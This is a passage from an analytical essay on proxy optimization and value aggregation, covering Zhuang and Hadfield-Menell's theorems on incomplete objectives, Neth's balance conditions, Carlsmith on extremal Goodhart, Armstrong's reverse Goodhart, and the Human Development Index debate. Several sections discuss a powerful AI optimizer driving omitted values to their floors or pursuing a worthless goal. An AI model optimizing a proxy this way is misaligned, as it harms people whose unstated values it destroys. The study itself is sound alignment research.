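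The size of the loss depends heavily on how value grows with resources. On a linear, unbounded view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others, so even a civilization that filled every reachable galaxy would have to use most of its resources in almost exactly the best way to achieve most of the possible value.

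Linear views are very fussy, but omitted attributes are not the main reason. Someone who cares only about pleasure has no second value to leave out. Yet if their view is linear, it still implies that almost all possible value is lost when civilization stays in one galaxy.

On a bounded view, value has a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution is probably so small that value rises almost linearly over that range, and the view is as fussy as a linear one. An easygoing view needs a ceiling on humanity's own contribution, low enough for a large civilization to approach. Even then, whether the view is easygoing depends on how it combines good and bad things.

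Suppose we measure flourishing in units of one common-sense utopia, which occupies a single star system. Let the value of x units be x/(1+x), so that one utopia has a value of 0.5 and the maximum possible value is 1. A civilization that fills all 10^22 stars within reach then has a value of almost 1. Now suppose one of those stars contains suffering as bad as one utopia is good. If we value good and bad separately, using a mirror-image curve for the bad, that star subtracts 0.5, and the value of the entire civilization falls to just under 0.5. If we instead subtract the bad from the good first and apply the curve to what remains, the value is still almost 1.

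Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to add up good and bad things separately, and they conclude that most bounded views are fussy too, since even a minute amount of suffering rules out a mostly great future. Subtracting the bad from the good first makes a view easygoing, but it has odd consequences. If vast amounts of good and bad cancelled exactly, adding a utopia around a single star would raise the future's value from zero to halfway up the scale.

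A ceiling on total value makes good futures easier to reach, whereas complementarity between attributes makes them harder to reach. We can combine the two by letting x be the number of star systems times the product of the ten factors. With one factor at 0.1 and the rest at 0.9, the product is about 0.04. In a single star system, this flaw lowers the value from 0.5 to about 0.04. Across 10^22 systems it makes almost no difference, because 4 percent of 10^22 is still enormous. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly say that scale can compensate for inefficient use of resources on a bounded view. But if one factor is exactly zero, x is zero regardless of the number of star systems.

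### Extreme optimization and shared power

Yudkowsky's three futures each lack something large. Carlsmith thinks readers easily draw a broader lesson from them, that extreme optimization for any slightly wrong objective tends to lead somewhere worthless. He credits Katja Grace with observing that leaving out boredom, contact with reality or consciousness is a rather specific way of being slightly wrong. But Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim himself. He has written that if someone starts with an exact thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, the value of what an AI would create falls off rapidly.

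The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen is called *extremal Goodhart*. A slightly wrong objective may agree well with the true one among familiar options, but a powerful optimizer searches a much larger space, where the agreement breaks down. An outcome that is the best possible by the wrong objective is then no more likely to be good, so we should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is hardly good at all. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

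An omitted attribute is one explanation, but it doesn't support the step about random arrangements. The optimizer picked a specific town, with as much health and learning as the budget allowed. How close that town is to worthless depends on the residents' preferences, which optimization doesn't change.

If every small difference in values were disastrous, people would also have to fear one another. Carlsmith's example is classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. Taken far enough, this reasoning implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, nor even their later selves, whose values might shift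 after reading a book. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would produce something much better than a universe of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal an AI might pursue.

One reply is that people would arrive at the same values if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Even if it is true, value could be just as fragile, and people would be safe from one another only because they no longer disagreed.

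Carlsmith's other qualification is that much of the danger depends on assuming that a single agent takes control of everything and then optimizes as hard as it can. People with different values manage to live together partly because laws, incentives and limits on power keep any of them from becoming a dictator. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that population growth keeps creating people with other values and shrinks everyone's share of power, yet few of us would be better off on an Earth with only 800 million people.

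Dividing power is not enough. Carlsmith points out that a world shared among makers of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks may not be much better than one full of paperclips. Someone who cares about the missing good needs to hold some of the power, though not necessarily much. One official who kept a single unit of the town's budget for the halls would save 78 percent under the product, but only 25 percent under the minimum.

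## The proof that optimizing an incomplete objective is costly, and what it assumes

In most of the examples so far, an optimizer takes all resources away from an omitted value, and we have mostly assumed that it would. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this from explicit assumptions. They also prove a more alarming result, which they summarize by saying that optimizing an incomplete objective leads to "arbitrarily low overall utility". The first result is simple and fairly robust, but the second depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall, which is easy to miss.

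### Why omitted attributes end at their floors

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for the level of each attribute people care about. A cost function C assigns a number to every state. In the town, C is health plus learning plus friendship, minus 12. Each attribute has a floor, and a state is feasible if C is zero or less and no attribute is below its floor. True utility U depends on all L attributes, while the proxy depends on only J of them, where J is less than L.

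U, C and the proxy are all continuous, and each rises whenever any attribute it depends on rises. For U, this means that people always want more of every attribute. For C, it means that more of any attribute always uses up resources.

The optimizer starts in some feasible state and moves through others until its proxy score approaches the highest score any feasible state allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about its route or speed.

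According to their Theorem 1, if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To see why, suppose the town settled at 5.9, 5.9, 0.2. Cutting friendship from 0.2 to 0.1 would free some money, because C rises with every attribute, and it wouldn't change the proxy score, which doesn't depend on friendship. The freed money would buy at least a little more health, which would raise the proxy score. So the optimizer can't settle there, or at any other state with friendship above its floor.

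This argument doesn't depend on true utility, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers a proxy that shares no attributes with what people value. Suppose people care only about x, and someone optimizes y because the two have usually been correlated. If both use the same resources, x ends at its floor. Neth suggests that this helps explain why the correlation between a measure and its target so often disappears once somebody optimizes the measure.

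The proof depends most on the assumption about C, since it fails if cutting friendship frees nothing that health or learning could use. One referee of the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell paper complained that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work" and that a hasty reader might think the theorems show more than they do.

### How low utility can go

Theorem 1 doesn't show that anyone is worse off. Under the plain sum, a split of 6, 6 and 0 is as good as any other way to spend the town's money, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may not be suboptimal. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the final state is bad.

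The theorem assumes that, if the floors are ignored, the states that the available resources allow and that people rate at utility u or higher form a compact set for every u. Then, however low u is, for any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, some floor for that attribute is low enough that optimization ends with utility at or below u.

A set of states is compact if it is closed and bounded. Closed means that the set contains its edge, which continuity guarantees here. Bounded means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state stays in the set. So the condition holds if moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is infeasible or has utility below u.

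In Neth's world of happiness x and beauty y, utility is x + y, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. This world meets the condition. Neither good can exceed 4.32, so a state with a utility of at least u must have at least u − 4.32 of each. The set of such states is therefore bounded.

Neth also gives a world that fails the compactness condition. Utility is x + 2y, and the affordable states are those with x + y ≤ 5. Starting from x = 4 and y = 0, we can keep adding one unit of y and removing two units of x. Utility stays at 4 while the cost keeps falling, so the set has no limit in that direction. In this world, optimizing y alone maximizes true utility, because y adds twice as much utility as x at the same cost. But optimizing x alone can still do harm. If y can fall no lower than −10, the optimizer ends with 15 units of x and a utility of −5. So when compactness fails, the theorem guarantees only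 that some incomplete proxy avoids serious loss, and others may still cause it.

The proof that compactness leads to a loss has three steps.

1. Fix u. Because the set of affordable states with utility of at least u is compact, one state in it has the highest proxy score of any state in the set. Call that state s*.
2. Starting from s*, lower an omitted attribute slightly and spend what this frees on an attribute in the proxy, as in Theorem 1. The new state has a higher proxy score than s*, and so a higher score than every affordable state with utility of at least u.
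3. If the floor is low enough to allow that step, the new state is feasible. The optimizer will eventually score higher than s*, and every affordable state that does so has a utility below u.

The floor in the theorem depends on the utility level, which someone must name first. A lower level requires a lower floor, and no single floor works for all levels. If the proxy in Neth's world contains only happiness, the optimizer ends with a total just under 4.32 plus the floor of beauty. A floor of −10 is enough to bring the total below −5, but to bring it below −1,000 the floor must be about −1,004.

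If the floors are fixed, the loss is therefore finite, because U rises with every attribute and no feasible state can be worse than one with every attribute at its floor. The phrase "arbitrarily low" describes a series of worlds, each with a lower floor than the last. It does not mean that utility in any one world will fall forever.

### Rising costs can replace diminishing returns

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a simpler test based on what they call *sensitivity*. The sensitivity of an attribute is its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost:

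sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is roughly how much utility people get from one more unit of resources spent on it. Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together guarantee compactness. First, each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero. Second, U and C are both sums of separate contributions, one from each attribute. Third, the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some fixed positive number.

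Sensitivity can fall because each extra unit adds less utility or because it adds more to the cost. In the content feed, it falls only because of the cost. Utility is the sum of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, so the marginal utility of each is always 1. The cost is the sum of their squares minus 100, so an attribute at level s has a marginal cost of 2s and a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Its sensitivity therefore falls from 0.5 at level 1 to 0.1 at level 5.

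Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start the feed with high diversity and well-being. Suppose these are each at 7, revenue and quality are each at 1, and the optimizer then raises revenue and quality together.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

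At first the optimizer makes people better off, because raising revenue and quality from a low level takes little away from diversity and well-being. In the last step it removes one unit each of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 units of revenue and quality combined. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, utility also rises, levels off and then falls, and it ends below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

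If the limit applied to the sum of the attributes instead of the sum of their squares, total utility would be the same in every row. The loss occurs even though utility is additive, the feed's attributes are perfect substitutes, and their returns never diminish. It occurs only because each additional unit of an attribute uses up more of the limit than the one before.

We can also describe the same feed with linear costs and curved utility. If we measure each attribute by the resources it uses, r = s², the feed has a budget of 100 units, and its utility is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts. This is the same as the earlier town example with square roots, but with four goods and a larger budget. The elasticity between the resources is 2, and the two omitted attributes had half the budget at the best allocation, so the retained-share formula gives one half, as before.

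Neth's world changes in the same way if we measure each good by the resources it uses, r = 2^x. The budget is then 20 and utility is a sum of logarithms, so σ is 1. A floor of zero on beauty always leaves it one unit of resources, and a floor of −10 leaves it about a thousandth of a unit. When the proxy contains only happiness, the retained share is 44 percent with the first floor and 1.4 percent with the second. So the deep floor that causes such a large loss when utility is a plain sum amounts to having almost none of an essential good, measured on a different scale.

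For additive utility functions, the results in the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell paper are distorted versions of results about linear utility. A referee raised this possibility but guessed that it was not quite true. We can measure each attribute by the utility it contributes, which makes utility a sum and moves all the curvature into the resource constraint. An elasticity of substitution therefore means little until we know the units. Attributes that are perfect substitutes in one set of units can have σ = 1 when we measure them by the resources they use. Someone deciding how to divide resources needs the elasticity between resources.

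The feed doesn't quite satisfy the assumptions of the theorems it illustrates. Squares rise again below zero, so a well-being level of −3 would cost as much as a level of +3. The optimizer would therefore stop at zero even if the floor were −1,000, and the total would never drop below 14.1. The eventual fall in utility, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute to Theorem 2, happens in the feed because the omitted attributes reach zero while the costs of the others rise. Neth's world is a better illustration because 2^x keeps getting smaller as x goes below zero. Its marginal cost therefore shrinks towards zero, which fails the third condition of Proposition 1, but the proposition's conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and the sets in Neth's world are still compact.

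### Too weak and too strong

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies do harm, and gives two reasons.

One problem is that compactness is too weak an assumption. A world can satisfy it and still have floors high enough that optimization improves things. Optimizing happiness alone makes Neth's world worse if it starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, but slightly better if it starts with 2 of each. The feasible states and the utility function are the same in both cases, so compactness doesn't determine which happens.

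Neth's other reason is that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If nothing can be worse than some utility level m, then every state that resources allow has a utility of at least m. Since lowering an attribute always uses fewer resources, we can lower attributes forever and remain in the set, so it can't be compact. Yet proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause problems when people choose under uncertainty.

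For example, Neth replaces x + y with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. It ranks states as the sum does, so the best state and the proxy's final state stay the same. With the floor of beauty at −10, the sigmoid falls from 0.999 at the best state to 0.003 at the proxy's final state. Theorem 2 doesn't apply, even though people have lost nearly all the utility they could have had.

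Neth is right about the theorem as stated, but the theorem is easy to repair. For any given u, the proof uses only the set of feasible states with utility of at least u. With the sigmoid, that set is compact for every attainable u strictly between 0 and 1, so the three steps still work at each of those levels. For example, a floor of −9 is enough to bring utility below 0.01. Under the repaired theorem, sufficiently low floors bring utility as close as we like to the worst possible level. No similar repair answers the objection that the condition is too weak, because the theorem covers only what would happen if floors were low enough, and the actual floors may not be.

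*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) avoids unbounded utility by assuming that the true reward always lies between −1 and 1. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold set between two benchmarks. In the first, a robot that acts at random falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot pursues a randomly chosen goal and may rearrange the whole world to achieve it. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed goal about outcomes produces a catastrophic result unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

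This shows that a catastrophe theorem doesn't need a scale with no lower bound. But the loss comes from giving the agent too little information, which could happen whether people's values are substitutes or complements. Marklund and colleagues also say that earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, leaves it unclear whether the bad scenarios are easy to avoid.

### Two conditions about balance

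Neth keeps Theorem 1 and replaces compactness with two other conditions.

*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. By Theorem 1, every omitted attribute is at its floor in the proxy's final state, so under Minimal Balance that state doesn't maximize true utility. People end up worse off than in the best feasible state, though they may still be better off than when they started.

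*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimization eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, but the example that starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty shows that the converse is false.

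Both conditions require less of the utility function than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which feasible states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are worse than the start. Replacing the sum with the sigmoid destroys compactness but doesn't affect either condition. Compactness also doesn't imply Minimal Balance. Neth's example gives x eight times the weight in the constraint and y twice the weight in utility, so utility is x + 2y and the feasible states are those with 8·2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. If both floors are at zero, the best state has x = 0, and optimizing y alone reaches it.

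Neth defends Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. Imagine that each attribute has a representative, and the representatives negotiate over a fixed pool of resources. The proxy is the deal that some of them would make without the others. A fair deal among all of them would surely give the absent ones something. But the analogy is not neutral about how values combine. Neth cites John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which the solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, so every party gains something whenever all of them can. Someone who thinks values add up like money would not accept that the best division of resources has to satisfy every representative.

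The defence of Actual Balance is more practical. Neth describes a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. Its papers now have some significance. The department could perhaps do better by publishing more papers that were each slightly less significant, but if their significance fell to the minimum, no number of papers would make up for the loss. More generally, Neth thinks that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is usually some reason for the way things are.

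We can apply the conditions to the town, with friendship omitted and its floor at zero, to see what they can detect. The last column assumes that the council has so far spent only part of its 12 units, dividing that part evenly, and shows how much it must have spent for Actual Balance to hold.

| True utility | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance, from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Fails | Never holds |
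| Sum with friendship counted double | Holds | Above 9 units |
| Sum of square roots | Holds | Above 8 units |
| Product | Holds | Above 0 units |
| Minimum | Holds | Above 0 units |

Under the plain sum, the town with 6, 6, 0 ties for best, so Minimal Balance fails and the proxy does no harm. If friendship counts double, a starting town with an even split scores more than the 12 points of the town without friendship once the council has spent more than 9 units. So a linear sum can satisfy both conditions if the omitted attribute has enough weight.

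For the square roots, the threshold of 8 units expresses the same quantity as the retained share, because 8 units spread evenly are exactly as good as the proxy's final state.

The conditions don't distinguish the product from the minimum, although the two respond very differently when friendship is scarce but not zero. Under both functions, a town with a hundredth of a unit of each good satisfies Actual Balance, so its residents would be worse off with 6 units of health, 6 of learning and no friendship. Many people would disagree, and anyone who would rather live in the town without friendship has to reject both functions, at least if zero friendship is taken literally.

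Actual Balance is also only one step from the conclusion it supports, because Theorem 1 establishes that the omitted attribute reaches its floor and Actual Balance assumes that this is worse than the status quo. Neth's argument is valid, and it identifies what someone who fears incomplete objectives needs to show. But the evidence for Actual Balance has to come from outside the model, by comparing life now with life in which a particular value is at its minimum.

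### What the proof leaves to fact

The theorems show that leaving out a value isn't necessarily safe just because utility is a sum, since rising costs or a deep floor can make a sum fall as far as a product. But they don't establish that diminishing returns make every omission a disaster.

The square roots and the logarithms, which both have diminishing returns, show why. With logarithms, a severe enough shortage of friendship brings the town's utility below any given level, but with square roots, friendship would have to fall below zero to bring it below 4.9. That can't happen if having no friends is only the absence of something good. But if life without friends can bring active misery, such as isolation or hostility, the scale extends below zero, and the square roots leave out the part of it that matters most.

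The product and the minimum don't always satisfy the theorem's assumption that U is strictly increasing in every attribute. Adding health doesn't raise the minimum when friendship is scarcest, and two negative levels multiply to a positive number. This doesn't matter for the minimum, because the proof that low floors lead to low utility doesn't use that assumption. For the product, we can measure each good by its logarithm, which ranks towns the same way as long as they have some of every good.

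The theorems describe where optimization ends, but not how long the damage takes. Suppose an official moves a tenth of the halls' remaining money to clinics and schools each year. After ten years, friendship is at 1.4 units, and the retained share under the product is still 85 percent. After fifty years, friendship is at 0.02 units, and the retained share is 23 percent under the product and 71 percent under the square roots. Residents who noticed the trend in the first decade would have time to reverse it, but they would have none if an optimizer made all the cuts in one night.

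Other forces may also keep an attribute above its floor. People make friends without the council's involvement, and the optimizer may not control everything that friendship depends on. Neth accepts that a lack of control could prevent the damage but thinks it unwise to rely on this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the loss by revising the proxy as conditions change or by holding the omitted attributes constant. A referee of their paper objected that choosing the right revisions seems to require already knowing the true utility function. Listing every attribute would not be enough either, because Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy with the wrong tradeoffs can select the worst of the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling.

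## The view that a missing value costs only its share

The proofs that incomplete objectives lead to very low utility assume that the contribution from an omitted good can fall very low. This may not be true of many goods. A town without music, for example, may lack only the benefit that music would add. If utility is a sum of separate contributions and none of them can fall far, leaving out a value loses only that value's share.

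Suppose people care about ten attributes, each now at level 1 and worth 1 point. Losing one leaves 9 points out of 10. The table shows what happens if the levels of the other nine then double, under three assumptions about how an attribute at level x contributes.

| Contribution at level x | All ten at 1 | One at 0, nine at 1 | One at 0, nine at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 2x/(1+x) | 10 | 9 | 12 |
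| x, with a cap of 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

With straight lines, doubling the other nine more than makes up for the loss. With the curve in the second row, which never reaches 2, raising the nine by a quarter is enough. With the cap, nothing makes up for the loss, because the other nine cannot grow any further. But the loss is never more than a tenth of the total, so a value can be impossible to replace without its loss being very large.

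### One final good

One reason to treat total value as a sum is monism, the view that only one thing is good for its own sake. Jeremy Bentham thought it was pleasure. On his view, friendship and music are worth having for the pleasure they bring, and pleasure from one source is as good as the same amount from another. If the town closes its halls, enough pleasure from elsewhere makes up for what residents lose. A monist can also say that friendship feels irreplaceable because few other things produce so much pleasure so reliably.

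But monism is a claim about what is finally good, and the means to it can still be complements. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, points to a formula that economists often use for the value of a whole life:

lifetime utility = years lived × utility per year

This is both a sum over years of a single final good and a product of two means to that good, longevity and whatever makes a year worth living. Extra consumption is worthless to someone with no time to enjoy it. Likewise, a hedonist might think that people in severe pain get little pleasure from music or company. So the additive view must also assume that how much each good adds to the final good doesn't depend on the levels of the others.

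### Testing the premise with a coin toss

Decision theorists have worked out the conditions under which a sum can represent people's preferences. The standard conditions go back to Peter Fishburn's work in 1965 and a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. In *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (1976), Keeney distinguishes two of them. Friendship is *preferentially independent* of health if people rank levels of friendship in the same order whatever their health. It is *utility independent* of health if they also rank gambles over friendship in the same order whatever their health. For example, someone who prefers five friends for certain to a coin toss between ten friends and none would have that preference whether well or ill.

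Utility independence is the stronger condition, but it doesn't guarantee a sum. If health and friendship are each utility independent of the other, utility takes the form

U = a·h + b·f + c·h·f

Here h and f are the separate utilities of health and friendship, each running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and a, b and c add up to 1. Utility is additive only if c is zero. That requires *additive independence*, meaning that people's preferences among gambles depend only on the chances of each level of each good, not on which levels occur together.

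A choice between two coin tosses tests this. The all-or-nothing toss gives people the best health and friendship on heads and the worst of both on tails. The mixed toss gives them the best health with the worst friendship on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each toss offers even chances of the best health and of the best friendship, so anyone with additive utility must be indifferent between them. In the formula, the all-or-nothing toss is worth 1/2 and the mixed toss (a+b)/2.

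Someone who is indifferent between the tosses has a+b = 1, so losing friendship from the best state lowers utility by exactly b, the same amount friendship would add without health. Someone who prefers the all-or-nothing toss has a positive c and loses b+c, which is all of their utility when utility is a pure product. Someone who prefers the mixed toss has a negative c and loses less than b. For example, if a and b are both 0.6 and c is −0.2, friendship would add 0.6 on its own, but a person who also has good health loses only 0.4 without it.

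Von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, ran tests of this kind with even-chance gambles for petrol and ground beef. In one gamble, subjects won 10 gallons of petrol and 8 pounds of beef on heads, and nothing on tails. Their choices violated additive independence strongly and systematically. They tended to prefer gambles with balanced outcomes to those with extreme ones, even when every amount of each good was equally likely in both. This counts against a simple sum, but a pure product predicts the opposite departure, since a preference for balanced outcomes corresponds to a negative c.

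It would be rash to conclude that people lose less than a good's share when it goes missing, because petrol and beef are minor goods and subjects also showed an unexplained bias towards whichever gamble they had matched to a standard earlier. Nor can the elasticity of substitution be inferred from choices between coin tosses, since functions that rank riskless outcomes identically can rank the tosses differently. Let the worst level of each good be 1 and the best be 4. The sum of logarithms, the product, and minus one divided by the product all rank riskless outcomes in the same order. With the sum of logarithms, people are indifferent between the all-or-nothing toss (both goods at their best or both at their worst) and the mixed toss (one at its best and the other at its worst). With the product, they prefer the all-or-nothing toss, which has an expected value of 8.5 against 4, and with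 the third function they prefer the mixed toss. The sum of logarithms also passes the test for additivity even though it makes both goods essential, so a defender of the additive view has to show separately that the loss from a missing good is finite.

Researchers had meanwhile found that weighted sums predict people's choices well. Von Winterfeldt reports correlations usually above 0.8 and often above 0.9 in experiments without risk. But Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had argued in 1974 that sums would predict well even if preferences were not additive, provided that people want more of every good and their judgements contain some error. For example, the town's product is close to 16 times the sum of the three goods, minus 128, when the split is near 4, 4, 4. This approximation gives 64 for any town whose goods total 12. The actual product is 60 for a town with 5, 4, 3, but zero for a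 town with 6, 6, 0.

### When the share is nearly everything

Even if utility is a sum, a single value's share can be nearly the whole total. Suppose each attribute contributes linearly to utility, costs are constant, and the council has 100 units of money. A unit spent on friendship yields 1 point, while a unit spent on any of nine other attributes yields 0.01 points. Since these yields never fall, the best budget puts everything into friendship and scores 100. An optimizer whose proxy leaves out friendship can score at most 1, so the town loses at least 99 percent of the utility it could have had.

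Today's spending may hide this. If the council now spends a tenth of a unit on friendship and the rest on other things, the town scores about 1.1, and friendship supplies 9 percent of that score. Residents who judged friendship by that share would expect its omission to lower the score by 9 percent. That is the correct loss relative to today's score, but it greatly understates the loss relative to the best score the town could reach. Extra health and learning could make up for the missing friendship only if the budget were a hundred times as large. The linear views that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss have the same structure, because they imply that the best use of resources matters far more than all the others.

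Caps solve this problem only if the town is rich. Suppose each attribute can contribute at most 1 point, and friendship needs one unit of money to reach its cap while each of the other nine needs 100. With 901 units, the town can get all 10 points, or 9 without friendship, which is a loss of a tenth. With 100 units, it can get 1.99 points, or 1 without friendship. With a single unit, it can get 1 point, or 0.01 without friendship, which is again a loss of 99 percent. The claim that leaving out one value loses only a tenth therefore assumes enough resources to bring every value close to its cap.

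### Going all out for one goal

Under linear value, putting everything into one goal can be the right policy even for someone who might lose by it. Armstrong's example is the robot that thinks the left square slightly more likely than the right to earn reward. Suppose a person cares only about the right square and has to approve the robot's policy before learning which square it favours, with each equally likely. Armstrong argues that this person should want the robot to pursue only its favourite, because a robot that moves back and forth wastes turns in the middle. The person would object only after learning that the favourite was the left.

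Suppose the robot has 101 turns and crossing the middle takes one of them. If it goes all out, the person has an even chance of 101 good turns, which averages 50.5. If it splits its time, the person gets 50 for certain. Going all out is slightly better when every turn is worth the same. But if returns diminish, so that n good turns are worth √n, splitting is much better, with a value of 7.1 compared with an average of 5.0 for going all out.

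Armstrong also lets goals overlap. If a new square earns 0.7 under one goal and 0.5 under the other, the expected reward there is about 0.6 a turn, against about 0.5 at either end, so the robot goes there and earns reward under both goals. But if a square earns 1.5 under the likelier goal and −0.1 under the other, the robot chooses that square even though doing so causes harm under the less likely goal.

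This argument does not justify leaving a value out altogether, because Armstrong assumes that the robot has considered both goals and that each had a fair chance of being the favourite. If the robot never considers the right square, the person who cares about it gets nothing, instead of an average of 50.5. Armstrong says that people need not fear single-minded optimization if the true goal is among the candidates and is not penalized for being complex, and if the optimizer weighs the candidates by probability, puts them on a common scale and accounts for diminishing returns. He thinks the hardest condition to ensure is that complex goals are not penalized. A reader of the post points out that the exact shape of diminishing returns is also hard to infer, and that averaging over several possible shapes gives most influence to the one that flattens most slowly. Armstrong replies that rescaling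 the candidates would deal with this.

### Why proxies should err on the bad side

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimize it. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong separates two claims that often go by this name. The first is that maximizing a proxy does no better than maximizing true utility, which is trivial. The second, which is not trivial, is that optimizing the proxy hard enough makes true utility fall, and Armstrong asks why anyone should expect that.

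Let U be the proxy and V the true utility, and suppose they agree in familiar conditions. Armstrong defines a mirror image, V′ = 2U − V, which also agrees with the proxy there. If optimization raises the proxy from 10 to 20 and lowers V from 10 to 6, it raises V′ from 10 to 34, a large gain for someone whose true utility is V′. A more natural example is a utilitarian who cares about total well-being but maximizes the well-being of the worst-off person. A related post, *All I know is Goodhart*, shows that if errors in the proxy are as likely to be favourable as unfavourable, they cancel in expectation, and maximizing the proxy is still the best choice. Anyone who expects proxies to do harm therefore needs information that breaks this symmetry.

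One reader of Armstrong's post objected that V′ is defined to include the proxy, so it is no surprise that the two rise together. Another gave a version of the extremal Goodhart argument that Carlsmith discusses. A third compared disaster to a marksman who aims well vertically and horizontally but forgets to make the bullet stop at the target.

Omitted attributes break the symmetry more directly. If true utility is the proxy plus friendship's contribution, then that contribution is the proxy's error. When the optimizer takes money from friendship to raise the proxy, friendship's contribution must fall, so the error moves in the bad direction. It would move in the good direction if more clinics brought more friendship. Armstrong also notes that the problem may shrink if people describe values with different variables, such as smoothed minimums of the old ones. An optimizer could then raise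 a variable substantially only by raising its scarcest ingredient.

### The Human Development Index

Economists have publicly debated the choice between sums and products. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index since 1990 as an alternative to ranking countries by income alone. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and the logarithm of income per head, each rescaled to run from 0 at a fixed minimum to 1 at a fixed maximum. Until 2010 it was the arithmetic mean of the three components, so a score of zero on one could lower it by at most a third of a point. The UNDP then switched to the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the components' product. Fleurbaey notes that, in the CES family, this moved the elasticity of substitution, σ, from infinity to 1.

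The UNDP wanted to end perfect substitution between the HDI's components and reward well-rounded development. *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, by Rodríguez, the UNDP's head of research on the reports, gives the example of a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic. Such a country should surely give health more emphasis than before, but the old formula gave health the same weight no matter how bad it was.

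Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, objected to the prices that the new formula puts on life. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra income would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was 51 cents per person per year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest valuation was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest.

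The formulas show where these figures come from. Let Y be income and L life expectancy. The extra income that makes up for a year of life is then

- old index: Y · ln(Ymax/Ymin) / (Lmax − Lmin)
- new index: Y · ln(Y/Ymin) / (L − Lmin)

For countries within the bounds, the old index valued a year of life at the same fraction of income everywhere because it used the logarithm of income. It therefore already valued a year of life 460 times as highly in the richest country as in the poorest. The geometric mean multiplies that gap by about 37, mainly because Zimbabwe's income of $176 was barely above the minimum of $163, which makes ln(Y/Ymin) less than 0.08. With a minimum of $100, the new index would have valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at almost $4.

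Rodríguez replied that the index is not a utility function but a measure of capabilities, the conditions people have for building a meaningful life. He argued that extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities in rich countries, so a year of life there has a very high implied dollar value. He also noted that the new formula changed the overall picture little, with sub-Saharan Africa at 62.3 percent of the world average instead of 64.1. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that anyone who cares about substitution has to care about tradeoffs, because they are the same thing. He agreed that perfect substitution had been a dubious feature of the old index.

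Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, argues for a return to the arithmetic mean. He holds that an extra year of life should count equally in every country, however poor or badly educated its people are. He also disputes the UNDP's claim that the geometric mean reflects every change. If a country scores 0.5 on health, 0.4 on schooling and 0 on income, raising health to 0.8 lifts the arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves the geometric mean at zero. He cites Ravallion's calculation that, with income and schooling unchanged, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country.

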